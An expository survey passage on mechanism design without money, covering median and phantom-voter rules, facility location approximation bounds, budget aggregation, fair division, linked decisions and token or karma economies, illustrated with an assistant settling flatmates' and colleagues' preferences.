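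Yu studies the choice of a range, a two-dimensional case that suits an assistant well. Suppose three colleagues tell an office assistant when it may phone clients, and they answer 8:00 to 16:00, 9:00 to 17:00 and 11:00 to 20:00. Taking the median start and the median end gives 9:00 to 17:00. Yu proves that with an odd number of people, this is the only rule that is efficient and strategyproof and treats people equally, and that with an even number no such rule exists. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025), which studies how a group can settle which actions to permit, shows that any strategyproof rule must decide the two ends of the range independently. But most of the protection against joint lies is lost, because the only rules for ranges that resist them either fix one end in advance or depend on a single person's answer.

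Taking the median separately for each decision can also produce an impossible combination, such as heater and oven settings that together blow the fuse. *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) shows that, for many sets of feasible combinations, the strategyproof rules are still generalized median schemes, but only those that meet an extra condition on how the separate decisions fit together. The most common limit on combinations is a fixed total.

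### Dividing a fixed amount

Suppose an office assistant has 30 hours of paid overtime to divide among three colleagues who want 4, 12 and 20 hours. Each cares only about her own share, and too much is as unwelcome as too little. Cutting every request in proportion would give them a reason to exaggerate.

The uniform rule starts from equal shares of 10 hours. The first colleague wants only 4, so she gets 4, leaving 13 for each of the others. The second wants 12 and gets 12, which leaves 14 for the third. In general, everyone gets the smaller of her request and a common cap, here 14, set so that the shares use up the total. If the total exceeds the sum of the requests, the cap becomes a floor, and everyone gets the larger of her request and the floor. With 45 hours to cover, the colleagues would work 12.5, 12.5 and 20.

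Only the third colleague gets less than she wants. Asking for more than 20 wouldn't raise the cap, and asking for less than 14 would reduce her share. Novikov credits the economists Yves Sprumont (1991) and Stephen Ching (1994) with proving that no other division rule is strategyproof, is efficient and treats people alike.

Novikov also describes a result from the Moscow school that links this rule to proportional cuts. If the assistant cuts requests in proportion but accepts none above 30 hours, then in equilibrium the colleagues ask for about 8.6, 25.7 and 30 hours and receive 4, 12 and 14. The uniform rule gives them the same shares without making them guess how much to ask for.

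### Splitting a shared budget

When everyone cares about the whole split, taking the median for each item separately can leave money unspent. Suppose an assistant is helping a residents' group divide 100 units among a garden, a playground and repairs. Ann wants to split them 40, 40 and 20, Ben wants 20, 20 and 60, and Cara wants 80, 0 and 20. The medians are 40, 20 and 20, which leaves 20 units unspent.

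Scaling the medians up so that they add to 100 fixes the total but lets Ann gain by lying. If she is truthful, the scaled split is 50, 25 and 25, which is 30 units from her ideal, summed over the three projects. If she reports 30, 50 and 20 instead, the split becomes about 43, 28.5 and 28.5, which is only about 23 units away.

Organizations have divided real money this way. The Optimism Collective, which funds software projects for a blockchain network, gave out over $100 million in its first four rounds. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) examined its voting rules. The first two rounds used a square-root rule and a mean, and the third and fourth used rescaled medians with various thresholds and caps. None of the four rules was strategyproof.

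Briman and colleagues recommend a method called moving phantoms, which other researchers introduced in 2019. With n voters, each project gets n + 1 phantoms, which all start at zero and rise together. For each project, the rule takes the median of the reports and the phantoms at every moment, and it stops when the medians add up to the budget. In one version the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. For Ann, Ben and Cara this version stops with the phantoms at 0, 30, 60 and 90, where the medians are 40, 30 and 30. The result is 20 units from Ann's ideal.

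If Ann now reports 30, 50 and 20, the garden's median drops from 40 to 30. This moves the split 10 units further from her ideal and leaves 10 units unspent. The phantoms then rise until the 10 units are spent, which can bring the split at most 10 units back toward her ideal. The split ends at a third for each project, about 27 units from her ideal. The same argument applies to every lie. If the phantoms stay fixed, a lie either moves a median away from the liar's ideal or leaves it unchanged, and moving the phantoms to restore the total can at most undo that harm. The proof assumes that people judge a split by adding up the gaps between each project's share and their ideal. It doesn't cover someone who cares only whether the playground gets enough to be built.

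Many budgets come in whole units, such as hours at a workshop or posts in a department. Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025), in *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, found that if the assistant runs the evenly spaced version and rounds the result by one of several standard methods, some people can gain by lying. They instead build the rounding into the phantoms, which then move up one at a time in whole steps. Every such rule is truthful if people also report in whole units.

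Some of these rules give unreasonable results. For example, when two voters split 4 units among three projects and report 4, 0, 0 and 3, 1, 0, one rule returns 2, 1, 1, so the third project receives a unit although neither voter wanted to fund it. With better-chosen phantoms, a rule can be roughly proportional when each voter wants to give all the money to a single project, but it cannot do much more for minorities. Suppose a group is large enough to deserve one unit, and all its members want to fund the same project. A modest requirement is that at least one member sees money go to a project she supports. Using a computer search, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues found that with three voters, four projects and 3 units, no truthful rule that treats voters alike can always meet this requirement.

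If people may ask for fractions, such as 2.5 hours, but the result must be in whole hours, then with three or more uses the only truthful rules that can reach every split are dictatorships. An assistant can instead round each person's report before applying a whole-unit rule. A lie can then bring the split closer to the liar's ideal by at most as many units as there are uses. With three uses, that limit is 3 hours, which is a lot in a 10-hour workshop, but only 3 dollars in a 10,000-dollar budget split in whole dollars, which is negligible.

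### Which settings have a single peak?

A temperature probably qualifies, as do the split of a budget between two uses and some measures of caution, such as the largest purchase an assistant may make without asking. Someone whose ideal limit is 50 dollars will almost certainly prefer 60 to 200.

Preferences over other measures of caution may not have a single peak. A user might want an assistant to check every step with her, or failing that to work entirely alone, because occasional questions interrupt her without catching many mistakes. Her preferences then have a peak at each end of the scale. Elections give some idea of how often preferences are single-peaked when nobody designed the options to lie on a line. Elkind and colleagues cite a study of real election data in which only 47 to 65 percent of voters fitted the single-peaked pattern, even though the researchers could pick two dimensions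 that suited the votes.

The guarantee applies to each person separately, so one user with two peaks doesn't give the others a reason to lie, though she may have one herself. Suppose a flatmate likes 25 degrees best, 18 next and 21 least, and the others report 18 and 21. If she reports 25, the median is 21, but she can get 18, which she prefers, by reporting 18. Under a median rule, the honest result always lies between her favorite and the result of any lie. The most she can gain by lying is therefore the largest rise in her utility as the outcome moves further from her favorite. If that rise is small for every user, the rule is approximately strategyproof.

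### Tasks with more than one good answer

The objection is more serious for complicated tasks, where the rewards can have many peaks. Suppose three colleagues share a research assistant that can deliver a thorough report, a half-finished draft or a one-line answer. These score 10, 2 and 0 for quality and 0, 5 and 10 for speed. A colleague who values each option at its quality plus 0.9 times its speed values them at 10, 6.5 and 9. She prefers both extremes to the middle, so asking each colleague for an ideal point on the line from thorough to fast and taking the median could tempt her to lie.

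If the colleagues disagree only about the weight on speed, the assistant can ask for their weights instead, take the median, and deliver the option that is best at that weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 2, the median is 0.9 and everyone gets the thorough report. The third colleague would rather have the one-line answer, but reporting a weight above 2 wouldn't help her, because the median would still be 0.9. A higher weight always leads to an option at least as fast, and someone who already finds the result too fast will not prefer a faster one. So as the weight moves away from a colleague's own, the result never gets better for her, even though her preferences over the options have two peaks.

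Elkind and colleagues call preferences single-crossing when the people can stand in a line so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers the first is on one side and everyone who prefers the second is on the other. When the number of people is odd, choosing the middle person's favorite option gives no one a reason to lie. Each person's preferences over the options can otherwise have any shape.

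So the number of peaks in the task matters less than the number of ways people disagree. If the colleagues also differ over how much cost matters, they have two weights to report, and how much someone gains by changing one will usually depend on the other. Taking the median of each weight separately then no longer guarantees truthful reports. This is a problem for training methods that take medians of learned reward weights. Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from actions whose consequences people have to live with, which does not require preferences to have a single peak.

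## How much welfare does a truthful rule give up?

The three flatmates lose nothing as a group by switching from the mean to the median. With ideals of 18, 20 and 25 degrees, the median lowers their total discomfort from 8 units to 7, and no other temperature does better. Any small move away from 20 brings one flatmate closer to her ideal and takes the other two further from theirs.

But suppose they care most about whoever is unhappiest. The best temperature is 21.5, halfway between the lowest and highest ideals, where nobody is more than 3.5 degrees from what she wants. A rule that picks this midpoint is as easy to exploit as the mean, since the third flatmate can get her 25 degrees by claiming her ideal is 32. The median is truthful, but it leaves the room 5 degrees colder than she wants.

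In *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed accepting this kind of welfare loss and measuring it. Computer scientists usually approximate because the exact answer takes too long to compute, but here the exact answer is trivial to compute, and the designer gives it up only because people would lie to influence it.

Their measure is the approximation ratio, which is the cost of the rule's outcome divided by the lowest possible cost, for whichever set of ideals makes this fraction largest. If the rule uses chance, its expected cost counts. A ratio of 1 means the rule is always optimal, and a ratio of 2 means it may cost up to twice as much as necessary. In the flat, the median costs 5/3.5, or about 1.43, times the minimum, but with other ideals it could do worse.

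A related measure, distortion, covers welfare lost even when everyone is honest. Suppose two flatmates each value curry at 6 and pizza at 5, while a third values pizza at 10 and curry at 0. A majority vote picks curry, worth 12 in total, although pizza is worth 20, because the ballots record which dish each person prefers but not how strongly. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare a rule achieves with such limited information. The ratio in this example is 20/12, so majority voting's distortion is at least that high. Researchers also apply distortion to assistance games, where a robot sees people's actions but not their utilities.

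### When the unhappiest person counts most

If a rule always picks a point between the lowest and highest answers, the largest discomfort is at most twice the smallest possible. Nobody ends up further from her ideal than the distance between the extremes, and even the midpoint leaves someone half that distance away. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no truthful rule without randomness can guarantee a smaller factor.

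Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2014), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, give a short version of the proof with two people. Suppose Ann's ideal is 18 and Ben's is 22. The midpoint leaves each of them 2 degrees away. A rule that beats the factor of 2 has to choose a temperature strictly between 18 and 22, because any other leaves one of them at least 4 degrees away. Say it chooses 21. Now suppose Ben's ideal is really 21 and Ann's is still 18. By the same reasoning, the rule has to choose a temperature strictly between 18 and 21, so Ben doesn't get 21 if he reports his ideal truthfully, but he does if he says 22. The rule is therefore not truthful, and the same argument works if it first chooses any other temperature between 18 and 22.

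Payments would remove the entire factor-of-2 loss. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that the assistant could use the midpoint if it charged each person for how far her report moves that point.

Randomizing can recover some of the lost welfare. The left-right-middle rule picks the lowest answer with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. For ideals of 18 and 22, the largest discomfort is 4 if the rule picks either end and 2 if it picks the midpoint. The expected largest discomfort is therefore 4/4 + 4/4 + 2/2 = 3, which is 1.5 times the minimum of 2.

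Ben has no reason to exaggerate. Suppose he says 24 when his ideal is 22. The midpoint moves from 20 to 21, which is 1 degree better for him and happens half the time. The highest answer moves from 22 to 24, which is 2 degrees worse and happens a quarter of the time, so the two effects cancel exactly. If he exaggerates so much that the midpoint passes his ideal, he is worse off on average. Without the lottery, the assistant could not use the midpoint at all, because Ben could pull it toward his ideal with no risk of getting the exaggerated temperature he named.

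No truthful lottery can guarantee an expected largest discomfort below 1.5 times the minimum. Suppose Ann's ideal is 18 degrees and Ben's is 22. Their expected distances from the outcome add up to at least 4 degrees, so one of them, say Ben, expects to be at least 2 degrees from his ideal. Now suppose Ben's ideal is 26 instead. The outcome must still be at least 2 degrees from 22 on average, because otherwise a Ben who wanted 22 would gain by claiming 26. The midpoint is now 22, where the largest discomfort is 4 degrees, and each degree away from it adds a degree to the largest discomfort. The expected largest discomfort is therefore at least 6 degrees, which is 1.5 times the minimum.

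Feigenbaum and colleagues also study measures between the total and the maximum, which add up the p-th powers of people's distances and take the p-th root. On these measures, the median's result can be up to 2^(1−1/p) times the minimum, and no other truthful rule without chance has a better guarantee. For p = 2 this factor is about 1.41, and a lottery can reduce it to 1.21. For whole numbers p above 2, lotteries have no better guarantee than the median alone if they mix the best point with individual people's ideals, fixed ranks such as the median, or both.

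### Two locations instead of one

Suppose an office assistant schedules the same briefing twice a day, and each of ten colleagues attends whichever session is closer to the time she prefers. One wants 8:00, eight want 15:00 and one wants 16:00. Sessions at 8:00 and 15:00 would inconvenience them by 1 hour in total.

Always choosing the best pair of times would tempt people to lie. Choosing the earliest and latest times requested is truthful, but here it gives 8:00 and 16:00, which puts people a total of 8 hours away from the times they want. With n people, this total can be n − 2 times the minimum. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) reports that no truthful rule without randomness has a better guarantee. With three sessions, no such rule that treats people alike can keep the total within a fixed multiple of the minimum, even for four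 people.

Using chance greatly reduces the welfare loss. The Proportional mechanism draws one colleague at random, then a second with probability proportional to the gap between the two colleagues' preferred times, and uses those two times. In the example, the colleagues' total distance from their preferred times is about 2.3 hours on average. The mechanism's worst-case factor is 4, however many people take part.

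Nobody improved on that factor from 2010 until 2026, when Ma and Peng reduced it to 11/3 in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*. One time in three, their method switches to a rule called Global Pair, which draws two people together with probability proportional to the distance between them. They also raised the lower limit by proving that no truthful rule can guarantee a factor below about 1.21, so much better rules may still exist.

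The loss also depends on where the facilities may go. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026) studies two different facilities that can be built only at listed sites, where people differ in which facility they need. On a line, the best factor for total distance is exactly 7 for deterministic rules and between 2.5 and 3 for randomized ones. In general metric spaces, the best factor for deterministic rules is 2n − 1.

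### Many settings at once

Suppose a town's assistant is choosing the site of a bus stop. Fifty residents live 1 kilometer east of the main crossing, fifty live 1 kilometer north of it, and one lives at the point 1 kilometer east and 1 kilometer north. The assistant takes the median in each direction separately. Since 51 of the 101 residents live 1 kilometer east and 51 live 1 kilometer north, the stop is placed at the lone resident's home. The other 100 residents each travel 1 kilometer in a straight line. If the stop were midway between the two groups, they would each travel about 0.71 kilometers.

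This is close to the worst possible case. On a map, separate medians give a total distance at most √2 (about 1.41) times the smallest possible, and no truthful rule that doesn't use randomness has a better guarantee. But the result depends on which way the axes point. If the assistant had measured northeast and northwest instead of north and east, the medians would have put the stop midway between the groups. Barak (2026) shows in *Facility Location Mechanism Design* that turning the axes by a random angle before taking the medians reduces the factor to 4/π (about 1.27). Everyone still has a reason to be honest, because the median rule is truthful for any axes and nobody's report affects the angle.

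Barak also shows that an assistant cannot do better than this by picking a resident at random, with any odds, and putting the stop at her home. If people live evenly spaced around a circle, the center is 1 radius from everyone, while each home is about 1.27 radii from the residents on average.

An assistant may control dozens of settings. Gravin and Jia (2025) proved in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d* that the approximation factor for separate medians stays below 1.55 however many settings there are. Researchers had long suspected that separate medians get steadily worse as settings are added, and the best known guarantee had been √d for d settings, or a factor of 10 for 100 settings. The new result assumes that each person's discomfort is the straight-line distance between her preferred settings and the outcome, so a degree of heat and a step of brightness need comparable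 scales.

For the unhappiest person, however, a truthful rule can barely improve on a dictatorship when there are many settings and many users. A dictatorship, which always gives one particular person her ideal, already keeps the largest distance from anyone's ideal to at most twice the minimum possible. Hastings and Ivkov (2026) prove in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* that the best guarantee of any truthful rule, even one that uses chance, approaches the same factor of 2 as the numbers of settings and people grow.

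### Adding a prediction

An assistant often has some idea of what people want before it asks. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions* (Walsh, 2025) analyzes a rule by Agrawal and colleagues that uses a prediction of the best outcome. If the prediction lies between the lowest and highest answers, the rule follows it. Otherwise, the rule picks whichever of those two answers is closer to the prediction. If the assistant predicts 21.5 for the flat, the rule sets the room to exactly the midpoint. If it wrongly predicts 30, the rule sets the room to 25, and the first flatmate is 7 degrees too warm, twice the error at the midpoint.

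A rule's consistency is its guarantee when the prediction is correct, and its robustness is its guarantee however wrong the prediction is. For the largest distance, this rule has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 2, so using the prediction can improve the guarantee and never worsens it. The rule is truthful because it is a median with every phantom voter at the prediction, like the landlord's rule with both phantoms at 19. However, the prediction must not depend on what people say. If the assistant learned it from the flatmates' earlier answers, they could exaggerate today to shift next month's default.

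For total distance on a map, the designer has to choose how far to trust the prediction. Another rule by Agrawal and colleagues adds copies of the predicted point to the reports before taking the medians. With half as many copies as people, the total distance is at most about 1.05 times the minimum if the prediction is correct, but it can reach 3.2 times the minimum if the prediction is wrong. With a tenth as many copies, these limits are 1.29 and 1.58. Barak's random turn lowers them slightly, to 1.27 and 1.56.

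Walsh points out that a guarantee can also depend on how the designer describes the goal. Suppose the thermostat runs from 10 to 30, and a person's utility falls evenly from 1 at her ideal to 0 at a distance of 20 degrees. Two people want 10 and 30, and the assistant wrongly predicts 10. The room goes to 10, so the second person is 20 degrees from her ideal. A setting of 20 would have left both people 10 degrees away, so the largest distance is twice what it could have been. But the second person's utility is 0, when both could have had 1/2, so the ratio of the best possible lowest utility to the one achieved has no limit. Walsh's remedy is to move any prediction outside 15 to 25 to the nearer limit. The best possible lowest utility is then at most 7/6 of what the assistant achieves when the prediction is right, and at most 2.5 times what it achieves when the prediction is wrong.

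### Choosing among unrelated options

Truthful rules give up unusually little welfare in location problems. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, measured the loss when people may have any preferences, as with dinner. In range voting, each person scores every option from 0 for her least favorite to 1 for her favorite, and the option with the highest total wins. This would maximize welfare if everyone scored honestly, but people have reasons to exaggerate.

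With m options, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's truthful rule picks an option at random three times out of four. Otherwise, it draws one voter at random and picks at random among her √m favorites. This guarantees at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the best possible welfare, which is only about 1 percent for 100 options. When there are many options and enough voters, no truthful rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more than about 5/m^(2/3) of the best possible welfare.

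A worst-case example shows how much welfare truthful rules can lose. Suppose an assistant picks one of 1,001 restaurants for a large group. A thousand people each love a different restaurant and care little for the rest. Another hundred each love ten restaurants of their own and like one further place, the same for all of them, almost as much. That place has a total score of about 100, and every other has about 2, but the hundred rank it eleventh. Now consider a truthful rule that treats all restaurants alike and draws one person at random to determine the choice. It draws one of the hundred about 1 time in 11. Even then, it can't pick her eleventh choice with a probability above 1/11, because it would then favor that choice over one she ranks higher, and she could gain by swapping the two on her ballot. Overall, the rule picks the common choice less than 1 percent of the time.

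With three options the loss is much smaller, and asking for scores helps. The best truthful rule based on rankings guarantees between 62 and 64 percent of the best welfare, while a rule that uses scores can guarantee over 66 percent. That rule mixes random dictatorship with a lottery by Feige and Tennenholtz, which draws one voter and reads her score a for her middle option. It picks her favorite with probability (4 − a²)/6, her middle option with probability (1 + 2a)/6 and her least favorite with probability (1 − a)²/6. If her true score is s, her expected utility is

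[4 − a² + s(1 + 2a)]/6,

which is highest when a = s. A higher score for the middle option costs her some chance of getting her favorite, so she reports the score at which the exchange stops being worthwhile. Even with scores, no truthful rule can guarantee 94 percent.

### Withholding goods instead of charging

When people receive separate shares, the assistant can reduce a person's share instead of charging money. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) starts from the proportionally fair division, which maximizes the product of people's values for their shares. Suppose Ann and Ben share a computing cluster with 10 hours by day and 10 by night. Ann values a day hour at 3 and a night hour at 1, and Ben has the opposite values. The proportionally fair division gives Ann the day hours and Ben the night hours, and each values their share at 30.

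Ben can gain by lying about his values. If he claims a day hour is worth twice as much to him as a night hour, the division gives him 2.5 day hours and the whole night, a share really worth 32.5 to him.

The Partial Allocation mechanism removes the temptation by giving each person only a fraction of her fair share. Write v(x) for what a person's share in division x is worth to her, and R(x) for the product of everyone else's values. She keeps the fraction R(x)/max R of her share, where max R is the highest product the others could have reached without her. If half a share is worth half as much, she ends up with

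v(x)R(x)/max R.

This is the VCG argument with multiplication in place of addition, so honesty is again her best strategy.

Without Ben, Ann would have all 20 hours, worth 40 to her. If Ben is honest, the division leaves her with 30, so he keeps 75 percent of his share, and the part he keeps is worth 22.5 to him. If he lies, the division leaves her with only 22.5, so he keeps 56 percent of a share worth 32.5, or 18.3. When both are honest, each gets 7.5 hours and 5 hours go unused. Both still do better than if they split the day and the night equally, which would be worth 20 to each.

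Cole and colleagues prove that their first mechanism gives everyone at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of her fair value, and that no truthful mechanism can guarantee everyone more than half. It wastes the most when people want the same things. If ten people with identical tastes share the cluster, each keeps only 39 percent of her fair share, although an equal split would have wasted nothing. Their second mechanism comes close to the fair values when many people compete for each item, as when Czech citizens bid for shares in 1,491 state firms in the early 1990s. Neither mechanism works for a thermostat, because the assistant cannot withhold part of the room's warmth from just one flatmate.

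### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A rule with a better worst-case ratio may do worse in a particular home. Under the left-right-middle rule, the largest discomfort is on average exactly 1.5 times the minimum whatever the flatmates want, because choosing either end makes it equal to the full spread of their ideals and choosing the midpoint makes it half the spread. The median's ratio varies between 1 and 2, and it is below 1.5 whenever the median lies in the middle half of the range. In the flat, the median of 20 leaves the unhappiest person 5 degrees from her ideal, while the left-right-middle rule leaves the unhappiest person 5.25 degrees away on average. It also raises the average total discomfort from 7 to 9.5 degrees.

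Some worst cases depend on arrangements that few groups will have, such as two equal clusters and one outlier. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) stresses that a lower bound of this kind shows only that some arrangements force the loss, not that most do.

Ma and Peng's guarantees are more informative because they depend on how far people are from their nearest facility, relative to the distance between the two facilities. For the ten colleagues, the guarantees are a factor of 3.9 for the Proportional mechanism and 3.1 for Global Pair. The actual costs are 2.3 and 2.4 times the minimum. Both rules do much better than their guarantees, but Global Pair does slightly worse than Proportional despite having the better guarantee.

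A ratio can also make a trivial loss look serious. *Discrete Truthful Heterogeneous Two-Facility Location* (Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) considers people at known points along a street who report whether they want a school, a library or both nearby. One of its truthful rules never adds more than two steps to the total distance. With four people, this could double the total. With a hundred people, half wanting the school and half the library, the minimum total is at least 1,250 steps, so the loss is below 0.2 percent.

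The expected cost of a rule that uses chance also doesn't show how much the outcome varies. The left-right-middle rule sets the flat to 18 degrees a quarter of the time and to 25 degrees another quarter. The flatmates may not mind if the assistant draws again every day, but they would have more reason to object if a single draw set the temperature for the whole winter.

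## Can a budget of tokens or votes replace money?

An assistant that runs a home makes many small decisions, and people rarely care about all of them equally. Suppose Ann and Ben's assistant must decide whether to leave the hall light on at night and whether to run the dishwasher at bedtime. On each question, each person is for or against, and getting their way is worth 1 or 2 units to them. The four combinations of position and value are equally likely, and their views on the two questions are unrelated.

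When two people disagree, the assistant would maximize social welfare by siding with whoever cares more, or by tossing a coin if they care equally. But if it decides each question separately, both will always say they care a lot. It then can't tell who cares more, so it can only take a vote and toss a coin to break ties.

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2004), Jackson and Sonnenschein propose settling both questions together. Ann and Ben must each mark exactly one question as important. When they disagree on a question, the assistant sides with the person who marked it, or tosses a coin if both or neither did.

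Suppose Ann wants the light on (worth 2 to her) and the dishwasher on (worth 1), while Ben opposes both and cares more about the dishwasher. Separate votes would both tie and be settled by coin toss. One time in four, each person would win the question they care about less and lose the other. In the linked version, the light goes on and the dishwasher stays off, so each gets their way on the question they care about more.

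Ann has no reason to mark the question she cares about less. As far as she knows, Ben is equally likely to mark either. If he disagrees with her on a question, marking it raises her chance of winning it from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth more on the question she cares about more. If she cares about both equally, she has to misstate how much she cares about one of them and may as well choose at random. These forced misstatements still cause mistakes. When Ann and Ben disagree and one of them cares more, the person who cares less wins half the time with separate votes and a quarter of the time with linked votes.

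### Linking many decisions

Forced lies become rarer as the number of decisions grows. Suppose Ann must mark exactly half the questions as important. With two questions, she misstates how much she cares on 25 percent of them on average. With 100 questions, she does so on about 4 percent, and with 10,000, on 0.4 percent.

The general mechanism starts from a rule f that the assistant would like to follow if everyone were honest. People report their preferences on K separate copies of a decision, but each person must make each possible report as often as an honest person would on average. The assistant then applies f to each decision as if the reports were true.

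Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works for any decision with finitely many options and possible preferences, if preferences are independent across people and decisions and each person's utilities add up across decisions. The rule f must also be efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected utility without lowering another's. Then, for every K, there is an equilibrium in which people are approximately truthful. As K grows, the chance that any given decision differs from what f would choose if everyone were honest falls to zero. People's utilities also approach those under f in every other equilibrium, and an approximately truthful person gets close to her expected utility under f whatever the others do. The result requires neither payments nor comparisons between different people's utilities.

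People stay honest because a ration leaves them little to gain from lying. If Ann swaps her reports on two decisions, she still makes each report just as often, so on average the others do as well as before. The swap can't make her better off, because the assistant could then build it into f and help her without hurting anyone, which would mean f wasn't efficient to begin with.

The original paper defined "approximately truthful" as telling the fewest lies the ration allows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, showed that people may tell more lies than that. Suppose an assistant orders dinner for one person on three evenings, and she must ask for curry, pizza and salad once each. She wants curry, curry and pizza, in that order. She needs to lie only once if she asks for curry, then salad, then pizza. But if she can't stand salad when she is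 in the mood for curry, she may prefer to ask for curry, then pizza, then salad, which takes two lies.

In general, a person with m possible preferences may lie up to m − 1 times as often as the ration requires. This loosens the definition only when m is greater than 2, and the theorem still holds because the share of lies still approaches zero as K grows.

Jackson and Sonnenschein estimate that the welfare loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, where K is the number of linked decisions, so cutting the loss to a tenth can take a hundred times as many decisions. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a finer ration for a buyer and a seller bargaining over many items, under which the loss shrinks exponentially as the number of items grows. But *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* shows that in a voting setting, no mechanism is fully efficient with a finite number of decisions.

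The decisions can arrive over time. The assistant can give each person a stock of each kind of report to draw on over the year. The guarantee then also requires people to be patient, because someone who cares mostly about this week will use up her strong claims too early.

### Votes that people can save or stack

Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2002, are a simpler version of the same idea. A group makes a series of yes-or-no decisions by majority, and a member who skips one vote can cast two later. According to Jackson and Sonnenschein, this can make everyone better off than separate votes, and people in experiments saved their votes roughly as they should. But the game has many equilibria, and some may not be improvements. Ann and Ben's rule is a stricter version, equivalent to giving each of them three votes and requiring each to cast at least one on every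 question. Because they can't pile up votes freely, it is easier to work out how to vote well.

Quadratic voting instead makes each extra vote on a question take more tokens than the last. Casting x votes uses x² tokens from a fixed budget. Suppose Ann has 25 tokens, cares about two questions with strengths 3 and 4, and thinks an extra vote is equally likely to tip either. If every vote took one token, she would cast all 25 votes on the second question. Under the quadratic rule, the number of tokens needed for one more vote rises roughly in proportion to the votes she has already cast on that question, so she does best when her votes are proportional to how much she cares. She casts 3 votes on the first question and 4 on the second, which uses 9 + 16 = 25 tokens.

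This works only if Ann thinks both questions are equally close. If she is sure the second will pass anyway, she will move her votes to the first. Someone who cared ten times as much about both questions would cast the same votes.

### How a token auction works

An assistant can use a token auction to allocate something that only one person can have at a time. Suppose three flatmates share a parking space for 300 evenings, and the assistant gives each of them 100 tokens at the start. Every evening, each flatmate bids as many of her remaining tokens as she likes. The highest bidder gets the space and gives up the tokens she bid, while the others keep theirs. Leftover tokens are worthless after the last evening.

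Before the last evening, a token has value because a flatmate who spends it tonight cannot spend it later. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines this value as λ, the future utility a person expects from one extra token. Something that gives her v units of utility now is then worth v/λ tokens to her. While λ stays constant, she treats tokens as people treat money in the standard theory. But λ depends on how many tokens she and the others have left, and it is zero by the last evening.

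*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares a flatmate's result with her ideal utility, which is what she would get from having the space on the third of evenings when she values it most. She can get about half of that even if the others work together to bid against her out of spite. Suppose she bids 2 tokens on each of her best 100 evenings out of 300, and has enough tokens to win 50 of them. The others have 200 tokens between them and don't know which evenings she wants, so to shut her out they must bid more than 2 every evening. Their tokens would run out before they had won 100 evenings, which leaves her enough good evenings to spend all her tokens.

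When many people share, no fixed bid guarantees a person more than half of her ideal, because rivals can always bid slightly more. Lin and colleagues show that she can guarantee herself about 59 percent by drawing each bid at random between 0 and 2.41 tokens. If rivals bid 1 token every evening, for instance, she outbids them 59 percent of the time. No strategy that draws from one fixed distribution can guarantee more than 60 percent.

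When many people share a space, no mechanism can promise everyone more than about 63 percent of their ideal, because they often want the same evenings. If three flatmates each need the space on a random third of evenings, then on average nobody needs it on 8 evenings out of 27. That leaves 19 evenings when it can go to someone who needs it, so the flatmates get at most 70 percent of their ideal on average.

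Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, shows that a flatmate can reach this ceiling over a long run if her bids also depend on how many tokens and evenings remain. She can guarantee herself an equal share of what three people with her tastes would get if the space always went to whoever valued it most, and she only has to know how her own needs vary. If its value to her is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, that share is 0.25 per evening, compared with 0.17 from taking turns and an ideal of 0.28. It follows that in any equilibrium of a long auction, no other way of allocating the space could give every flatmate more than 1.283 times what she gets in that equilibrium.

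### Converting a mechanism that uses money

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer devised a general way to replace the payments in a truthful mechanism with tokens. A planner estimates how much money each person would spend over the whole series of decisions and gives them about that many tokens, as *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) explains. The assistant then runs the original mechanism for each decision and charges in tokens. Someone who exaggerates runs out early and has no say in later decisions. According to *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026), both the welfare loss and the gain from misreporting vanish as the series gets longer.

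*To Spend or to Gain* (2024) criticizes the method for leading to complex mechanisms and requiring the planner to know exactly how everyone's values are distributed. An assistant in a new household doesn't know this distribution, which is a reason to prefer the plain auction.

### Karma

In the parking auction, tokens disappear when people spend them, so the system has to end or restart. A karma economy recycles them. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a highway with priority lanes. Drivers bid karma each day, and the highest bidders spend karma to use the fast lanes. At the end of the day, the system shares out this karma among all users, so a driver who gives way today has more to bid tomorrow.

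Elokda and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the equilibrium maximizes the product of people's long-run utilities, which is also the objective in the proportionally fair division of a computing cluster. Doubling the scale of one person's utility doubles the product for every allocation, so the best allocation stays the same. The system therefore doesn't need a common scale for comparing one driver's urgency with another's.

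The case for karma rests partly on how people react to prices. The economist William Vickrey proposed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952, but Manhattan didn't begin charging drivers until 2025. After protests and lawsuits, the peak toll was $9 instead of the planned $15.

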